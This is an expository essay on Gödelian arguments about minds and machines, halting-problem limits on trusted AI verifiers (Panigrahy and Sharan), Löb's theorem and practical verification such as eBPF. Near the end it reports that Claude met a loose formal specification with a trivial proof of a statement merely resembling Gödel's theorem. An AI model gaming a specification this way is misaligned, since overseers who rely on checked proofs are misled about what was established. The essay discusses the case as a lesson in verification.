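Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives an example of how hard it can be to know whether a system is consistent. The example is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, added as a new axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain program, which searches for a counterexample, never stops. If the hypothesis is false, the program finds a counterexample, Peano arithmetic can verify it, and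 the enlarged system is inconsistent. If the hypothesis is true, the enlarged system has only true axioms and is consistent. So anyone who knows whether the system is consistent knows whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. That question was open when Koellner wrote, so mathematicians could not tell whether the system was consistent, even by examining it from outside.

Lucas could answer that an ideal mind, with unlimited time and no lapses, would eventually work out whether any given formal system is consistent. But as Koellner points out, a mind that knew this for every formal system would know every truth of the form "this program never stops". Anyone who starts by granting minds this ability has already assumed that they can solve the halting problem, and so that they are not machines.

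The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas replies that our inconsistencies are mistakes, which we withdraw when we notice them. He adds that a truly inconsistent system would assert any statement, which people don't do. He also considers a machine with a rule that hides its contradictions, such as rejecting the longer of two conflicting proofs, but finds it too arbitrary to model a reasoning mind.

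This describes well how people treat contradictions they have found, but it does not show that there are none left to find. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in ordinary thinking and turned out to be inconsistent. The people who relied on it were still not willing to assert just any statement. He adds that we must assume our own consistency to think at all. That may be true, but a machine could make the same assumption. A machine can also prove that if it is consistent, its Gödel formula is true. To do better, a person needs to know that the machine is consistent. LaForte, Hayes and Ford have likewise objected that we do not know our own reasoning to be consistent.

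C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962) that his argument looks like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" and cannot settle whether mechanism is true. The counterexample associated with Whiteley is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas could consistently assert it, it would be false. So if he asserts only truths, he cannot assert it, and the sentence is true. Everyone else can assert it, but only because it is not about them, so this does not show that their minds are more powerful than his.

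Roger Penrose, the mathematical physicist who revived the argument in 1989, rejects such comparisons. Critics had constructed similar sentences about him, and Penrose (1996) replied that they resemble the paradoxical "This sentence is false", whereas Gödel's formula is ordinary mathematics. That difference is real, but `searcher` provides an example without the paradox. Suppose some sound machine produces the same mathematical output as Lucas, and `searcher` looks through that output for the claim that `searcher` never stops on its own text. When run on its own text, `searcher` will never stop, and Lucas will never establish this, though a colleague who knows that the machine is sound could.

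### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. He allowed that both might be true.

Suppose that every statement an ideal human mathematician could prove is true. If some machine could list exactly these statements, they would be the theorems of a sound formal system. The `searcher` built for that system would then run forever, and no human could ever prove that it does. So either no machine can produce this list, or there are programs that run forever but that no human could ever prove run forever.

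Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He believed the first alternative was true and the second false, but did not think he could prove either belief. He accepted that a machine might be equivalent to mathematical intuition, but held that we could not then know both exactly which machine it was and that it worked correctly.

Koellner reconstructs the argument in a formal theory, using assumptions that favour Lucas's side. The ideal mind knows every logical truth, can draw any consequence of what it knows, knows only truths, and knows that it knows them. William Reinhardt proved that Gödel's disjunction follows from these assumptions. Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson also determined which versions of mechanism are compatible with them:

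| Version of mechanism | Compatible? |
|---|---|
| Some machine has exactly the ideal mind's mathematical output | yes |
| The ideal mind knows that some machine does | yes |
| There is a particular machine that the ideal mind knows to have that output | no |

The second and third versions differ only in the order of "knows" and "there is", much as the halting theorem depends on the order of "there is" and "every". An ideal mind could know that it was equivalent to some machine without being able to know which one. Lucas refutes the third version, but a mechanist needs only the first to be true.

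The disjunction depends on assumptions of its own. Charlesworth (2016), in *A Theorem about Computationalism and "Absolute" Truth*, says that a well-known weakness of the disjunction is its assumption that a formal system equivalent to the mind would have to be consistent. Feferman quotes the logician George Boolos, who thought it far from obvious what it means to say that a mind is a finite machine. Koellner is sceptical of the idea of an ideal mind, and accepts it only to show that Lucas's argument fails even then.

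### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose presented his case in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and extended it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His basic conclusion is that human mathematicians do not find mathematical truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this but points out that our reasoning might still follow a sound algorithm whose soundness we cannot establish.

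Penrose does not find that credible. He argues that mathematicians do not follow rules they cannot understand. They reduce a proof to steps they can see are correct, so he thinks they should also be able to see that the axioms and rules of their own system are correct. Chalmers answers that a program equivalent to a mathematician might be a simulation of a whole brain. We could convert it into axioms and rules, but a single rule might then be about as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by inspecting it whether it was valid.

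Penrose also asks how natural selection could have produced an algorithm able to handle advanced mathematics, when such mathematics made no difference to our ancestors' survival. He thinks selection favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. But a general capacity for reasoning could have helped our ancestors whether or not it was computable, so this argument does not support either view over the other. Penrose describes the unknowable algorithm as far-fetched but not logically impossible.

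His second argument, new in 1994, does not require anyone to inspect the algorithm. In outline:

1. Suppose that a formal system *F* captures every method of proof available to me. Call this supposition "I am *F*".
2. My methods are sound, so *F* is sound. Adding a true statement to a sound system keeps it sound, so *F′*, which is *F* together with "I am *F*", is sound too.
3. The Gödel formula of *F′* is therefore true, and *F′* cannot prove it.
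4. But I have just derived that formula from "I am *F*" by my own methods. *F′* has the same methods and the same supposition, so it can prove the formula after all.

The contradiction is supposed to show that I am not *F*, whatever system *F* may be.

Chalmers thinks this argument avoids the obvious faults of earlier ones, and he locates the problem in step 2, where I rely on knowing that I am sound. He shows that even a weaker assumption, that I am certain of my own consistency, leads to a contradiction. Let *G* be a statement equivalent to "I do not accept *G*". If I accepted *G*, I would also accept that I accept it, and so would contradict myself. I can follow this reasoning, so I accept that if I am consistent, I do not accept *G*. If I also accept that I am consistent, I must accept that I do not accept *G*. That amounts to accepting *G*, so I have contradicted myself. This reasoning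 needs only modest assumptions about how I reason about my own beliefs. Because the contradiction arises whether or not my mind is a machine, Chalmers concludes that we should give up the claim to be certain of our own consistency.

Penrose replies that a mind can safely trust itself if it considers only statements of the form "this computation never stops". He imagines a mind that asserts such a statement exactly when it is true. This mind can believe in its own soundness without contradiction because Chalmers's *G* does not have that form, so the mind never has to assert or deny it.

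That example works, but the restriction does not clearly rescue the argument. "I am *F*" does not have the restricted form either, and step 4 depends on what follows from it. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner finds that a formal version needs notions of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability. Such notions easily produce paradoxes. According to *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, no consistent theory permits a straightforward formal version of the argument. The same paper constructs a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy succeeds, but only by relying on a feature that the paper describes as pathological.

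### Repeating Gödel's step

Lucas's claim that the mind "can always go one better" suggests starting with Peano arithmetic, adding the statement that it is consistent, then adding the statement that the resulting system is consistent, and so on. Turing investigated how far this can go in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938, published 1939). Combining the axioms of all the stages numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on gives a single system, called stage ω. Adding the statement that this system is consistent gives stage ω + 1, and the process continues from there. These extended stage numbers are ordinals.

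A proof checker needs a finite description of each stage. For stage ω, the description can be a program that takes a number *n* and produces the axioms of stage *n*. Many programs do this, and Turing found that the choice among them affects what can be proved. For any program `p` that never stops, some description of the stages up to ω + 1 yields a proof that `p` never stops.

The trick, slightly simplified, is to build `p` into the description. To produce stage *n*, the description first runs `p` for *n* steps. If `p` has not stopped, it produces the usual stage *n*. If `p` has stopped, it instead produces a system with an axiom asserting that system's own consistency. Such a system is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. Peano arithmetic can prove that if `p` ever stops, the combined system at stage ω is inconsistent. Stage ω + 1 adds the statement that the combined system is consistent,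 so it proves that `p` never stops.

If `p` never stops, the description produces only the usual stages, and the proof can be trusted. If `p` does stop, the description produces an inconsistent system, which also "proves" that `p` never stops. So to know whether to trust the proof, one must already know whether `p` stops. Turing wrote that his completeness theorem "as usual is of no value". He explained that it shows a suitable ordinal logic can prove Fermat's last theorem if the theorem is true, but that accepting the required description of the stages in effect assumes the theorem.

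Feferman extended these results in 1962. He showed that adding consistency statements is not enough to prove every truth of the form "this program stops on every input". His completeness theorem shows that one can prove every truth of arithmetic, including these, by adding stronger statements. At each stage, one adds, for every property that arithmetic can express, the statement that any number the system proves to have the property does have it.

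The difficulty is again in choosing the path. *Feferman's Completeness Theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives a new proof that shows this clearly. For any statement of arithmetic, it constructs a program that arranges certain numbers in an order. This order is a well-order, meaning that no sequence in it descends forever, exactly when the statement is true. Repeating Feferman's step along the order gives a proof of the statement. But the path is legitimate only if the order is a well-order, and determining that amounts to determining whether the statement is true.

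No single path reaches even every true statement that a program never stops. Pakhomov and colleagues point out that if one did, a computer could list everything provable along it and so confirm every case of non-halting without error, which is impossible. The procedure of repeatedly adding that the system is sound is therefore incomplete until someone supplies the right descriptions, and no algorithm can supply them for every case.

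Turing saw his ordinal logics as a way of separating two parts of mathematical reasoning, ingenuity and intuition. Ingenuity arranges the steps of a proof, and patient mechanical search could in principle replace it. Intuition makes judgements that do not come from conscious reasoning, such as recognising that a description represents an ordinal. The logics leave ingenuity to machines and show exactly where intuition is needed, but they give no evidence that human intuition always succeeds there. According to *Progressions of theories*, a 2003 post to a logic mailing list, one of these systems counts as part of our mathematical knowledge on condition that we know its label stands for an ordinal. People do know this for many labels, and when they can state what they know as an axiom, a proof checker can use it too.

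### If a program can simulate human checking

Suppose some program can simulate a person who checks programs, along with the paper, colleagues and computers that the person uses. If that person had a method for correctly deciding whether any given program halts, the simulation would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so on this assumption people can't either. Both people and the simulation may still prove that many particular programs halt or run forever.

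Penrose would reject the assumption. He accepts that individual mathematicians make errors, but he thinks they can correct these errors by an ideal standard that is beyond computation. He expects the explanation to come from a non-computable theory of physics that, he says, nobody has discovered yet. But even if human thought is not computable, people may still be unable to solve the halting problem. For example, an endless series of coin tosses will almost certainly not match the output of any program, but it does not help anyone find out which programs halt.

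The record of human success is finite, so it cannot settle whether human insight goes beyond any algorithm. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued against Penrose that some computer program could reproduce everything a given person will ever write or say. Penrose replied that whoever wrote the program would need to understand the mathematics to put in the right answers. This is a good reason to doubt that the program explains understanding. But a finite table of correct answers exists whether or not anyone knows how to fill it in, so no number of solved cases can show that the solver did something uncomputable.

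Feferman, who found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, argued instead from how mathematicians work. They find proofs through experience, rules of thumb and flashes of insight, rather than by generating every possible proof until the right one appears. He thought there were no general rules for how they do this, and he wrote in 1995 that machines could not share in their understanding. Since then, AI systems have found proofs that mathematicians had sought for generations. People are no longer the only ones who can find difficult proofs, whether or not these systems understand what they prove.

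If no program can simulate human checking, the halting theorem does not rule out a human method for deciding whether any given program halts. But nobody has shown that people have one.

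## A program that a trusted verifier cannot certify but its users can

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) come closer than Lucas or Penrose did to showing that people can verify something a given algorithm cannot. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, they show how to construct, for any AI verifier that is never wrong and that people trust, a program that always stops. The verifier's users can prove that the program stops, but the verifier cannot certify it.

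### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

In this setting, an AI system receives a problem and either answers it or abstains, for example by returning "don't know". A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, however often it abstains. If the system is randomised, every answer it has any chance of giving must be right. A group of people trusts the system if everyone in the group assumes it is accurate. They may base this assumption on proofs, tests or both, and it may be false. A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person can solve a problem and prove the solution correct, the system has a non-zero chance of solving it too. The main theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once.

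Panigrahy and Sharan revised *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* for a 2026 conference. In the first version, they called accurate systems "safe" and human-level systems "AGI". The revised version uses the narrower terms "accurate" and "human-level", which describe the result better. Under the first version's definition, a system that correctly explained how to make a poison would have counted as safe.

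The main example is a verifier *A* that receives a program and returns "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". A program is well-behaved if it stops on every input. If *A* is accurate, it is sound, and its negative verdicts are also correct. A verifier that always returns "don't know" is accurate too, so the theorem is interesting mainly for verifiers that can classify many programs.

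### A program that consults its verifier

Suppose first that *A* always stops and involves no randomness. Now write this program, which takes no input:

```
asker():
    if A(asker) = "well-behaved":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

The first line runs *A* on the text of `asker` itself, which `asker` can reconstruct by a standard technique. If *A* returns "well-behaved", `asker` loops forever and the verdict is false, so an accurate *A* never returns it. Any other answer sends `asker` to the `else` branch, where it stops. "Not well-behaved" would therefore also be false, so *A* must return "don't know".

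The program `contrary` led to a contradiction because the procedure always had to answer yes or no. An accurate *A* avoids the contradiction by abstaining, but it then fails to certify `asker`, which does stop. Users who assume that *A* is accurate can conclude from the reasoning above that `asker` stops, so by the definition, *A* does not have human-level reasoning.

In this simple case the users do not need to trust *A*. Because *A* always stops, they can run `asker` and see what it does. *A* cannot check `asker` this way, because a run of `asker` includes a run of *A* on `asker`, which would include another run of `asker`, and so on until *A* reached whatever limit makes it stop.

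### Why the general proof uses traces

If *A* may run forever, the simple argument fails. `asker` could wait forever for a verdict, and then the users would be wrong to conclude that it stops, although *A* had made no false claim. Panigrahy and Sharan's general proof avoids running *A* at all. Its program receives another program *P* and a text *T*, which is supposed to be a trace, meaning a complete record of the steps of one finished run of *A* on *P*. In outline:

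```
trace_asker(P, T):
    if T is not a valid trace of A run on P:
        return 0
    if T ends with the verdict "well-behaved"
            and (P, T) is a valid input for P:
        return "Not" followed by the output of P on (P, T)
    return 0
```

A trace is finite, so comparing it with *A*'s code always finishes, even if some runs of *A* never finish. If the trace is invalid or ends with a verdict other than "well-behaved", `trace_asker` stops at once. If the trace is valid and ends with "well-behaved", and *A* is accurate, then *P* stops on every input, including (*P*, *T*), and `trace_asker` stops soon afterwards. So if *A* is accurate, `trace_asker` stops on every input.

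Now suppose that some run of *A* certified `trace_asker`, and give `trace_asker` its own text and the trace of that run. It would have to return "Not" followed by the output of the very run it is in. No text is equal to itself with "Not" in front, so the run never finishes, and the verdict was false. An accurate *A* therefore never certifies `trace_asker`. (Panigrahy and Sharan state this step for every *A*, but it needs accuracy. An inaccurate *A* could certify the program, which would then call itself forever.)

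Traces also let the proof cover verifiers that use randomness. If *A* had even a tiny chance of certifying `trace_asker`, some valid trace would record that certification, so an accurate *A* has zero chance of certifying it. The proof applies to any verifier that is itself a program, including a language model. Users do need to trust *A* here, because the claim covers infinitely many inputs and no number of runs can confirm it.

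### Harm, plans and probabilities

Panigrahy and Sharan suggested in the first version of the paper that the result would extend to other semantic properties, and they prove this in the revision. They take one program that has a given property and one that lacks it, then construct a new program that runs *A* on its own code. If *A* certifies that the new program has the property, the new program behaves like the one that lacks it. Otherwise, it behaves like the one that has it. The proof requires that *A* always stop and that running *A* never by itself give the calling program the property. The second condition holds automatically for properties that depend only on outputs, since running *A* and ignoring the result leaves the output unchanged.

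The paper applies this to harm, defined as entering certain states during a run. Here *A* must always stop, and it must not enter a harmful state, because otherwise every program that called *A* would be harmful. Then there is a harmless program that *A* cannot certify as harmless.

Such a program need not be malicious. Suppose a robot is safe only with its speed limit on, and its controller removes the limit if *A* certifies the controller as safe. An accurate *A* rightly does not certify the controller, since doing so would make the robot dangerous. The limit therefore stays on, and the controller is safe. Anyone who knows that *A* is accurate can work out that the controller is safe.

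For planning, Panigrahy and Sharan start from a program that stops if *A* returns "does not halt" for it and otherwise loops forever. If *A* is accurate, this program never stops, but *A* cannot report that. The argument works even if *A* may run forever, because the program then runs forever too. They turn the program into a planning problem in which each state is a configuration of the program, each move is one step of its run, and the goal is a configuration in which it has stopped. The users can prove that no plan reaches the goal, while *A* abstains. If *A* always stops, another version has a plan that reaches the goal. These problems have little in common with ordinary planning, because every state allows only one move and the only question is whether the path reaches the goal.

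Another theorem replaces accuracy with calibration. A calibrated verifier may give different answers on different runs, and the frequency of an answer serves as its probability. If *A* returns "halts" for a program with probability *p* above zero, the program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of *p*. The same rule applies to "does not halt". Panigrahy and Sharan's program estimates *p* by running *A* on the program's own text many times. It loops forever if the estimate is above one half and stops if the estimate is below. The estimate is right with probability at least 0.99.

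The program almost never halts if *p* is above one half, and almost always halts if *p* is between zero and one half. If *p* is exactly one half, the estimation usually goes on forever. In all three cases the true probability is too far from *p* for *A* to be calibrated, so a calibrated *A* that always stops must have *p* = 0. The program then halts with probability at least 0.99, and *A* never returns "halts". According to the theorem, *A* abstains on every run, but the proof does not quite establish this, because *A* could return "does not halt" on a fifth of its runs and still satisfy the definition of calibration.

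### A short proof against a trillion steps

Real verifiers and the programs they check run for a limited time, and the result has a version for that case. *A* now receives a program and a number *T*, and the question is whether the program stops within *T* steps. The program, simplified, is:

```
timed_asker():
    if A(timed_asker, T) = "does not stop within T steps":
        stop
    else:
        loop forever
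```

Let *T* be a trillion, and suppose that everything in `timed_asker` apart from the run of *A* takes 100 steps. The users reason that if *A* returns "does not stop within *T* steps", the verdict is true, because *A* is accurate. If *A* returns anything else, or never finishes, `timed_asker` runs forever. Either way, `timed_asker` does not stop within a trillion steps.

*A* must run for more than 999,999,999,900 steps before it can correctly return this verdict. If it stops sooner, it has to abstain. If it returned the verdict after a billion steps, for example, `timed_asker` would stop after 1,000,000,100 steps, well within the limit, and the verdict would be false. At a billion steps per second, *A* needs almost 17 minutes to return a verdict that its users can prove in a few sentences. If *T* is 10^24, *A* needs about 32 million years, while only the number changes in the users' proof.

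Running the program for *T* steps settles the question, so undecidability cannot be the cause here. As noted earlier, no general method is appreciably faster. Panigrahy and Sharan add that even when a short proof exists, a particular accurate verifier may be unable to use it. They also state the result in terms of graphs. Each state of the program is a point, each step is an arrow, and the question is whether a halting state can be reached from the start. On a graph with *T* points, *A* may need nearly *T* steps to answer a question that has a proof of fixed length. The gap therefore remains even though real computers have limited memory.

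### Where the users' advantage comes from

Besides watching a run of `asker`, the users have to assume that *A* is accurate. The definition of human-level reasoning requires a person to have a proof, and a proof that uses this assumption counts in the theorem. This standard is generous, because people who assumed some true but unproved conjecture could "prove" it in one line, and a system that abstained would then fall short of human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan could answer that users may have good evidence that *A* is accurate, but then the users' conclusion about `trace_asker` is only as certain as that evidence. If tests had misled them about *A*, it might certify `trace_asker`, which would then fail to stop on some input while its users were sure that it always stops.

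A second verifier *B*, with the premise "*A* is accurate" among its axioms, can also derive in a few steps that `trace_asker` stops on every input. John Harrison did something similar with a real program, HOL Light, a proof assistant with a small core, or kernel, that checks all its proofs. As Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) recount in *HOL in HOL*, he proved the kernel sound and consistent using HOL Light itself with one extra axiom, which postulates a very large universe of sets. Without the extra axiom, he proved this for the kernel minus its axiom of infinity.

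Benzmüller and Kirchner determine where the extra strength becomes necessary for a closely related logic. Without an axiom of infinity, an interpretation with a single object shows that the logic is consistent. One can even add infinitely many axioms, "there are at least *n* objects" for each number *n*, and still prove consistency without extra strength. The extra strength becomes necessary with an axiom stating that some function sends different objects to different objects but misses at least one object, as the function from *n* to *n* + 1 misses 0. No finite collection has such a function. Benzmüller and Kirchner argue from Gödel's second theorem that once this axiom and a choice axiom are added, proving the logic consistent takes a stronger system. People who rely on the stronger system have to accept its additional axiom, just as *B*'s users have to accept that *A* is accurate.

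Panigrahy and Sharan write that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they do not aim to separate human reasoning from every AI system. Even *A* may be able to follow the users' reasoning. If *A* is a language model, it could print a complete proof that `asker` stops, provided that *A* is accurate. But it cannot return the verdict "well-behaved" for `asker`, because that would make the verdict false. Lucas was in the same position with the sentence he could not consistently assert.

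People can also be in *A*'s position. A terminal could ask a committee of experts whether the terminal's own program will stop, and loop forever if they answer yes. A committee that never makes a false claim cannot answer yes. Any other answer stops the program, so a colleague who trusts the committee and knows that it always gives some answer can correctly say that the program will stop. By Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, this accurate and trusted committee of humans does not have human-level reasoning. They write that they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior, only that people can solve some problems the system cannot, but the colleague can likewise solve a problem that the committee cannot.

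### Löb's theorem

Adding the users' premise, "*A* is accurate", to *A*'s axioms produces a new verifier *A′*, which can certify the old `trace_asker`. But as Panigrahy and Sharan point out, *A′* has a `trace_asker` of its own that it cannot certify, and the same happens if developers retrain *A* to recognise the program. Anyone who was right to trust *A* can also trust *A′*, so the users can certify the new `trace_asker` even though *A′* cannot.

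A stronger axiom would be "whatever this system proves, including with the help of this axiom, is true". A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to this axiom, as it is to the Gödel machine. Let *F* be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, and let "provable" mean provable in *F*. If *F* proves "if *S* is provable, then *S*" for a sentence *S*, then *F* proves *S*.

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a textbook, introduces the proof with a trick. Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" and suppose that it is true. Then, by what it states, Santa Claus exists. So if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is exactly the sentence. It is therefore true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable", which arithmetic can express:

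1. Gödel's method gives a sentence *L* that *F* proves equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *S*".
2. Suppose that *L* is provable. Then "if *L* is provable, then *S*" is provable too. It is also provable that *L* is provable, because *F* can check the proof. Therefore *S* is provable. *F* can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if *L* is provable, then *S* is provable".
3. By assumption, *F* proves "if *S* is provable, then *S*". So *F* proves "if *L* is provable, then *S*".
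4. This is equivalent to *L*, so *F* proves *L*. By checking that proof, *F* also proves "*L* is provable".
5. From steps 3 and 4, *F* proves *S*.

In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes. Löb was answering this question, and his theorem implies that such a sentence is provable. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also follows from Löb's theorem when *S* is "0 = 1". If *F* could prove that "0 = 1" is not provable, it would also prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", and so by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. By the same theorem, a system with the bolder axiom would prove every statement, including false ones.

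Suppose *A* searches all the proofs in *F* and certifies a program when it finds a proof that the program stops on every input. The users' premise then includes the claim "if *F* proves that `trace_asker` stops on every input, then it does". By Löb's theorem, *F* can prove this claim only if it also proves that `trace_asker` stops on every input. *A* would then find that proof and wrongly certify the program. So if *A* is accurate, it cannot prove its own reliability, even for this one program.

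*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* also applies Löb's theorem to a person's beliefs. Suppose that an algorithm could decide which mathematical sentences someone believes, and that these sentences are consistent with Peano arithmetic. If the person believed "1 + 1 = 3 does not follow from my beliefs", then 1 + 1 = 3 would follow from their beliefs. So the person cannot believe this sentence, even though it would be true.

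Reasoning with probabilities may get around the theorem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses a hypothetical estimator that would treat the existence of an argument for a claim as a reason to believe it, though later arguments could outweigh that reason. The paper calls this discussion speculative because nobody yet has a clear picture of how such an estimator would work. Even an estimator that could trust itself in this way might be unable to certify every program that its users can. The calibrated verifier also uses probabilities, and there is still a program that it fails to recognise.

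### Relying on a single AI verifier

Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their examples are worst cases, and that an accurate, trusted system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems. But they think the limits of such systems are worth knowing when so much money is going into building them. They add, more speculatively, that programs may plausibly call a general-purpose AI system with questions about themselves, and the robot controller is an example of how this could happen.

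A laboratory that relies on one accurate AI verifier should expect it to abstain on some programs of this kind. This is a minor problem, because engineers can rewrite such a program so that its behaviour does not depend on the verifier's verdict, or have it checked by a person or a second verifier with grounds to assume the first verifier is accurate.

Using two verifiers, *A* and *B*, still leaves a gap, because a program can consult both and loop forever if either certifies it. If both verifiers are accurate and always stop, neither can certify that program. Two verifiers based on formal systems also cannot each take the other's reliability as an axiom. If *A* proves *S*, then *B* can check that proof and, using its axiom that whatever *A* proves is true, prove *S* too. *A* can prove this implication, and it has the axiom that whatever *B* proves is true. So *A* can conclude that whatever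 *A* proves is true, and by Löb's theorem it then proves everything. In any chain of such verifiers, people need other grounds for relying on the last one.

The theorem does not help a laboratory find out whether its verifier is accurate. If the verifier's formal system includes Peano arithmetic, then by Gödel's second theorem it can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so such a proof would be no reassurance. A mistake about accuracy matters most for programs like the robot controller, where a certificate can cause the harm it is supposed to rule out.

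Even an accurate verifier checks a proof only against the specification it is given. *Auto formalisation of Goedel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (2026) describes a project that used Anthropic's Claude to produce a formal proof of Gödel's theorem. The specification required a certain function to list every provable statement but did not require it to exclude unprovable ones. Claude found a very simple proof of a statement that looked like Gödel's theorem but was mathematically unrelated to it. An accurate verifier could accept such a proof, and so could a second one, so the mistake can be noticed only by someone who knows what the theorem is supposed to mean.

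## The view that only programs built to be checked need checking

People who verify software for a living seldom treat undecidability as an obstacle, because nobody asks them to judge arbitrary programs. The proof of Rice's theorem used a program that squares its input only if some unrelated program stops. A calculator company would refuse to use that program. It needs one squaring routine, which its engineers can write with a reason in mind why it works. If they write the reason down precisely enough, a computer can check it. If the check fails, they can change the program until it passes.

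On this view, a checker that rejects some correct programs does little damage, since a similar program can usually do the same job and pass. CSER gave the same answer to the harming problem, but here decades of working software support it. Whether it applies to AI depends on whether the programs people want can pass.

Engineers can make the check feasible either by restricting programs to a class that a tool can check automatically or by keeping a general-purpose language and requiring each author to supply a certificate.

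### Restricted classes

One restriction is to allow only finitely many states. A tool called a model checker can then explore every state the system can reach. For example, a crossing might have two traffic lights, A and B, and a marker for whose turn it is. Both lights start red, and A has the first turn. When both are red, the light whose turn it is goes green. It then goes red and passes the turn to the other. The system has eight possible states, but it can reach only four: both red with A's turn next, A green, both red with B's turn next, and B green. It then returns to the start. None of these four states has both lights green, so the lights will never be green together, however long the system runs. The number of states grows quickly with memory, so engineers often check a simplified model of a large system.

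Type checkers work on a program's text and make sure that each operation receives data of the right kind. A typical one would reject this fragment, although the faulty line can never run:

```
if 2 > 1:
    return 5
else:
    return 5 + "five"
```

Total languages go further and exclude programs that run forever. Turner argues for them in *Total Functional Programming*, saying that functional programs should obey simple algebra and that functions which may never return break it. For example, the function f(n) = f(n) + 1 never returns, and subtracting f(n) from both sides gives 0 = 1.

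A total language can guarantee halting by limiting its loops. Meyer and Ritchie (1967) studied programs in which every loop repeats a number of times fixed on entry. A language with this rule has no place for the earlier loop that subtracts 2 from x while x is positive, because nothing in the loop's text limits the number of passes. But it accepts this version, which does the same thing:

```
x = n
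repeat n times:
    if x > 0:
        x = x - 2
```

### The eBPF verifier

Linux computers routinely run programs from a restricted class. A system called eBPF lets users load these small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for tasks such as filtering network traffic. A fault in one could crash the machine or expose its memory, so a verifier in the kernel examines each program before it runs.

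According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier simulates the program along every path from the first instruction. At each step it records what every register (a small storage slot in the processor) might contain, such as a pointer of a certain kind or a number within a certain range. It rejects a program that reads a register before anything has written to it. Before reading the first 14 bytes of a network packet, a program must test whether the packet is at least that long, and the verifier permits the read only on the branch where the test succeeds. If a path reaches an instruction in a state that an earlier, accepted state covers, the verifier skips the rest of the path.

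That documentation describes a first step that rejects every loop, but *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) reports that current verifiers accept some loops and explore them repeatedly. To keep the work finite, the verifier stops after exploring a million instructions, a figure given in the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*. The Q&A also says that the only way to know whether the verifier will accept a program is to try to load it.

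Sun (2025), in a proposed kernel patch titled *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. In outline:

```
w = a random 32-bit number
w = w shifted right 31 places, filling with the sign bit
w = w AND -134
if w > -1: exit
if w != -136: exit
read a register that nothing has written to
```

After the shift, every bit of `w` is a copy of the original sign bit, so `w` is 0 or −1. The AND operation then gives 0 or −134, so the program always exits before the last line. But the verifier tracks each bit separately and doesn't record that they are all copies of one sign bit. In binary, −136 differs from −134 in one bit, so the verifier treats −136 as possible, follows the path to the forbidden read and rejects the program.

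Here a programmer could delete the last line. Sun reports that real cases can take substantial rewriting by trial and error, especially inside deep loops. So incompleteness does make extra work for programmers in practice, though eBPF's users evidently find it worthwhile. The verifier checks that programs use memory safely and stop, but a program that passes may still block the wrong packets.

### What guaranteed halting costs

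No total language can express its own interpreter, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. Suppose that one could, and that `run(p, x)` returned the result of any program `p` in the language on input `x`. Then this would be a program in the language too:

```
diagonal(p):
    return run(p, p) + 1
```

When `diagonal` receives its own code, it must return its own result plus one, and no number equals itself plus one. In a general-purpose language the call would never return, so there is no contradiction. Meyer and Ritchie similarly concluded from the halting problem that a language able to describe arbitrarily complex computations must also be able to describe infinite ones.

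The argument assumes that programs are given as plain data, such as text or numbers. Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg surprised many specialists by building a self-interpreter for System Fω, a total language. Andrej Bauer then found, in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016), that practically any total language with numbers and pairs has a self-interpreter under their definition. Roughly speaking, his code for a program is a pair that contains the program itself, and his interpreter takes it out. Bauer admits that this abuses the definition and asks for a better one. An agent that writes programs as text and then runs them needs an interpreter that works on plain data.

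An interpreter with a step limit avoids the problem. A total language can express `run(p, x, steps)`, which runs the program `p` on input `x` for at most `steps` steps, and `p` can be written in a general-purpose language. With a limit of 10^40 steps, this interpreter would complete every run that anyone could wait for.

The other drawback of total languages is that they make some programs much longer. Harper (2014), in *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems*, argues against these languages using a theorem that Manuel Blum published in 1967. For any total language that can compute with natural numbers, and any rate of growth, such as 2^(2^*n*), there is some function that the language can express only with a program that is longer, by at least that rate, than the shortest one in a general-purpose language.

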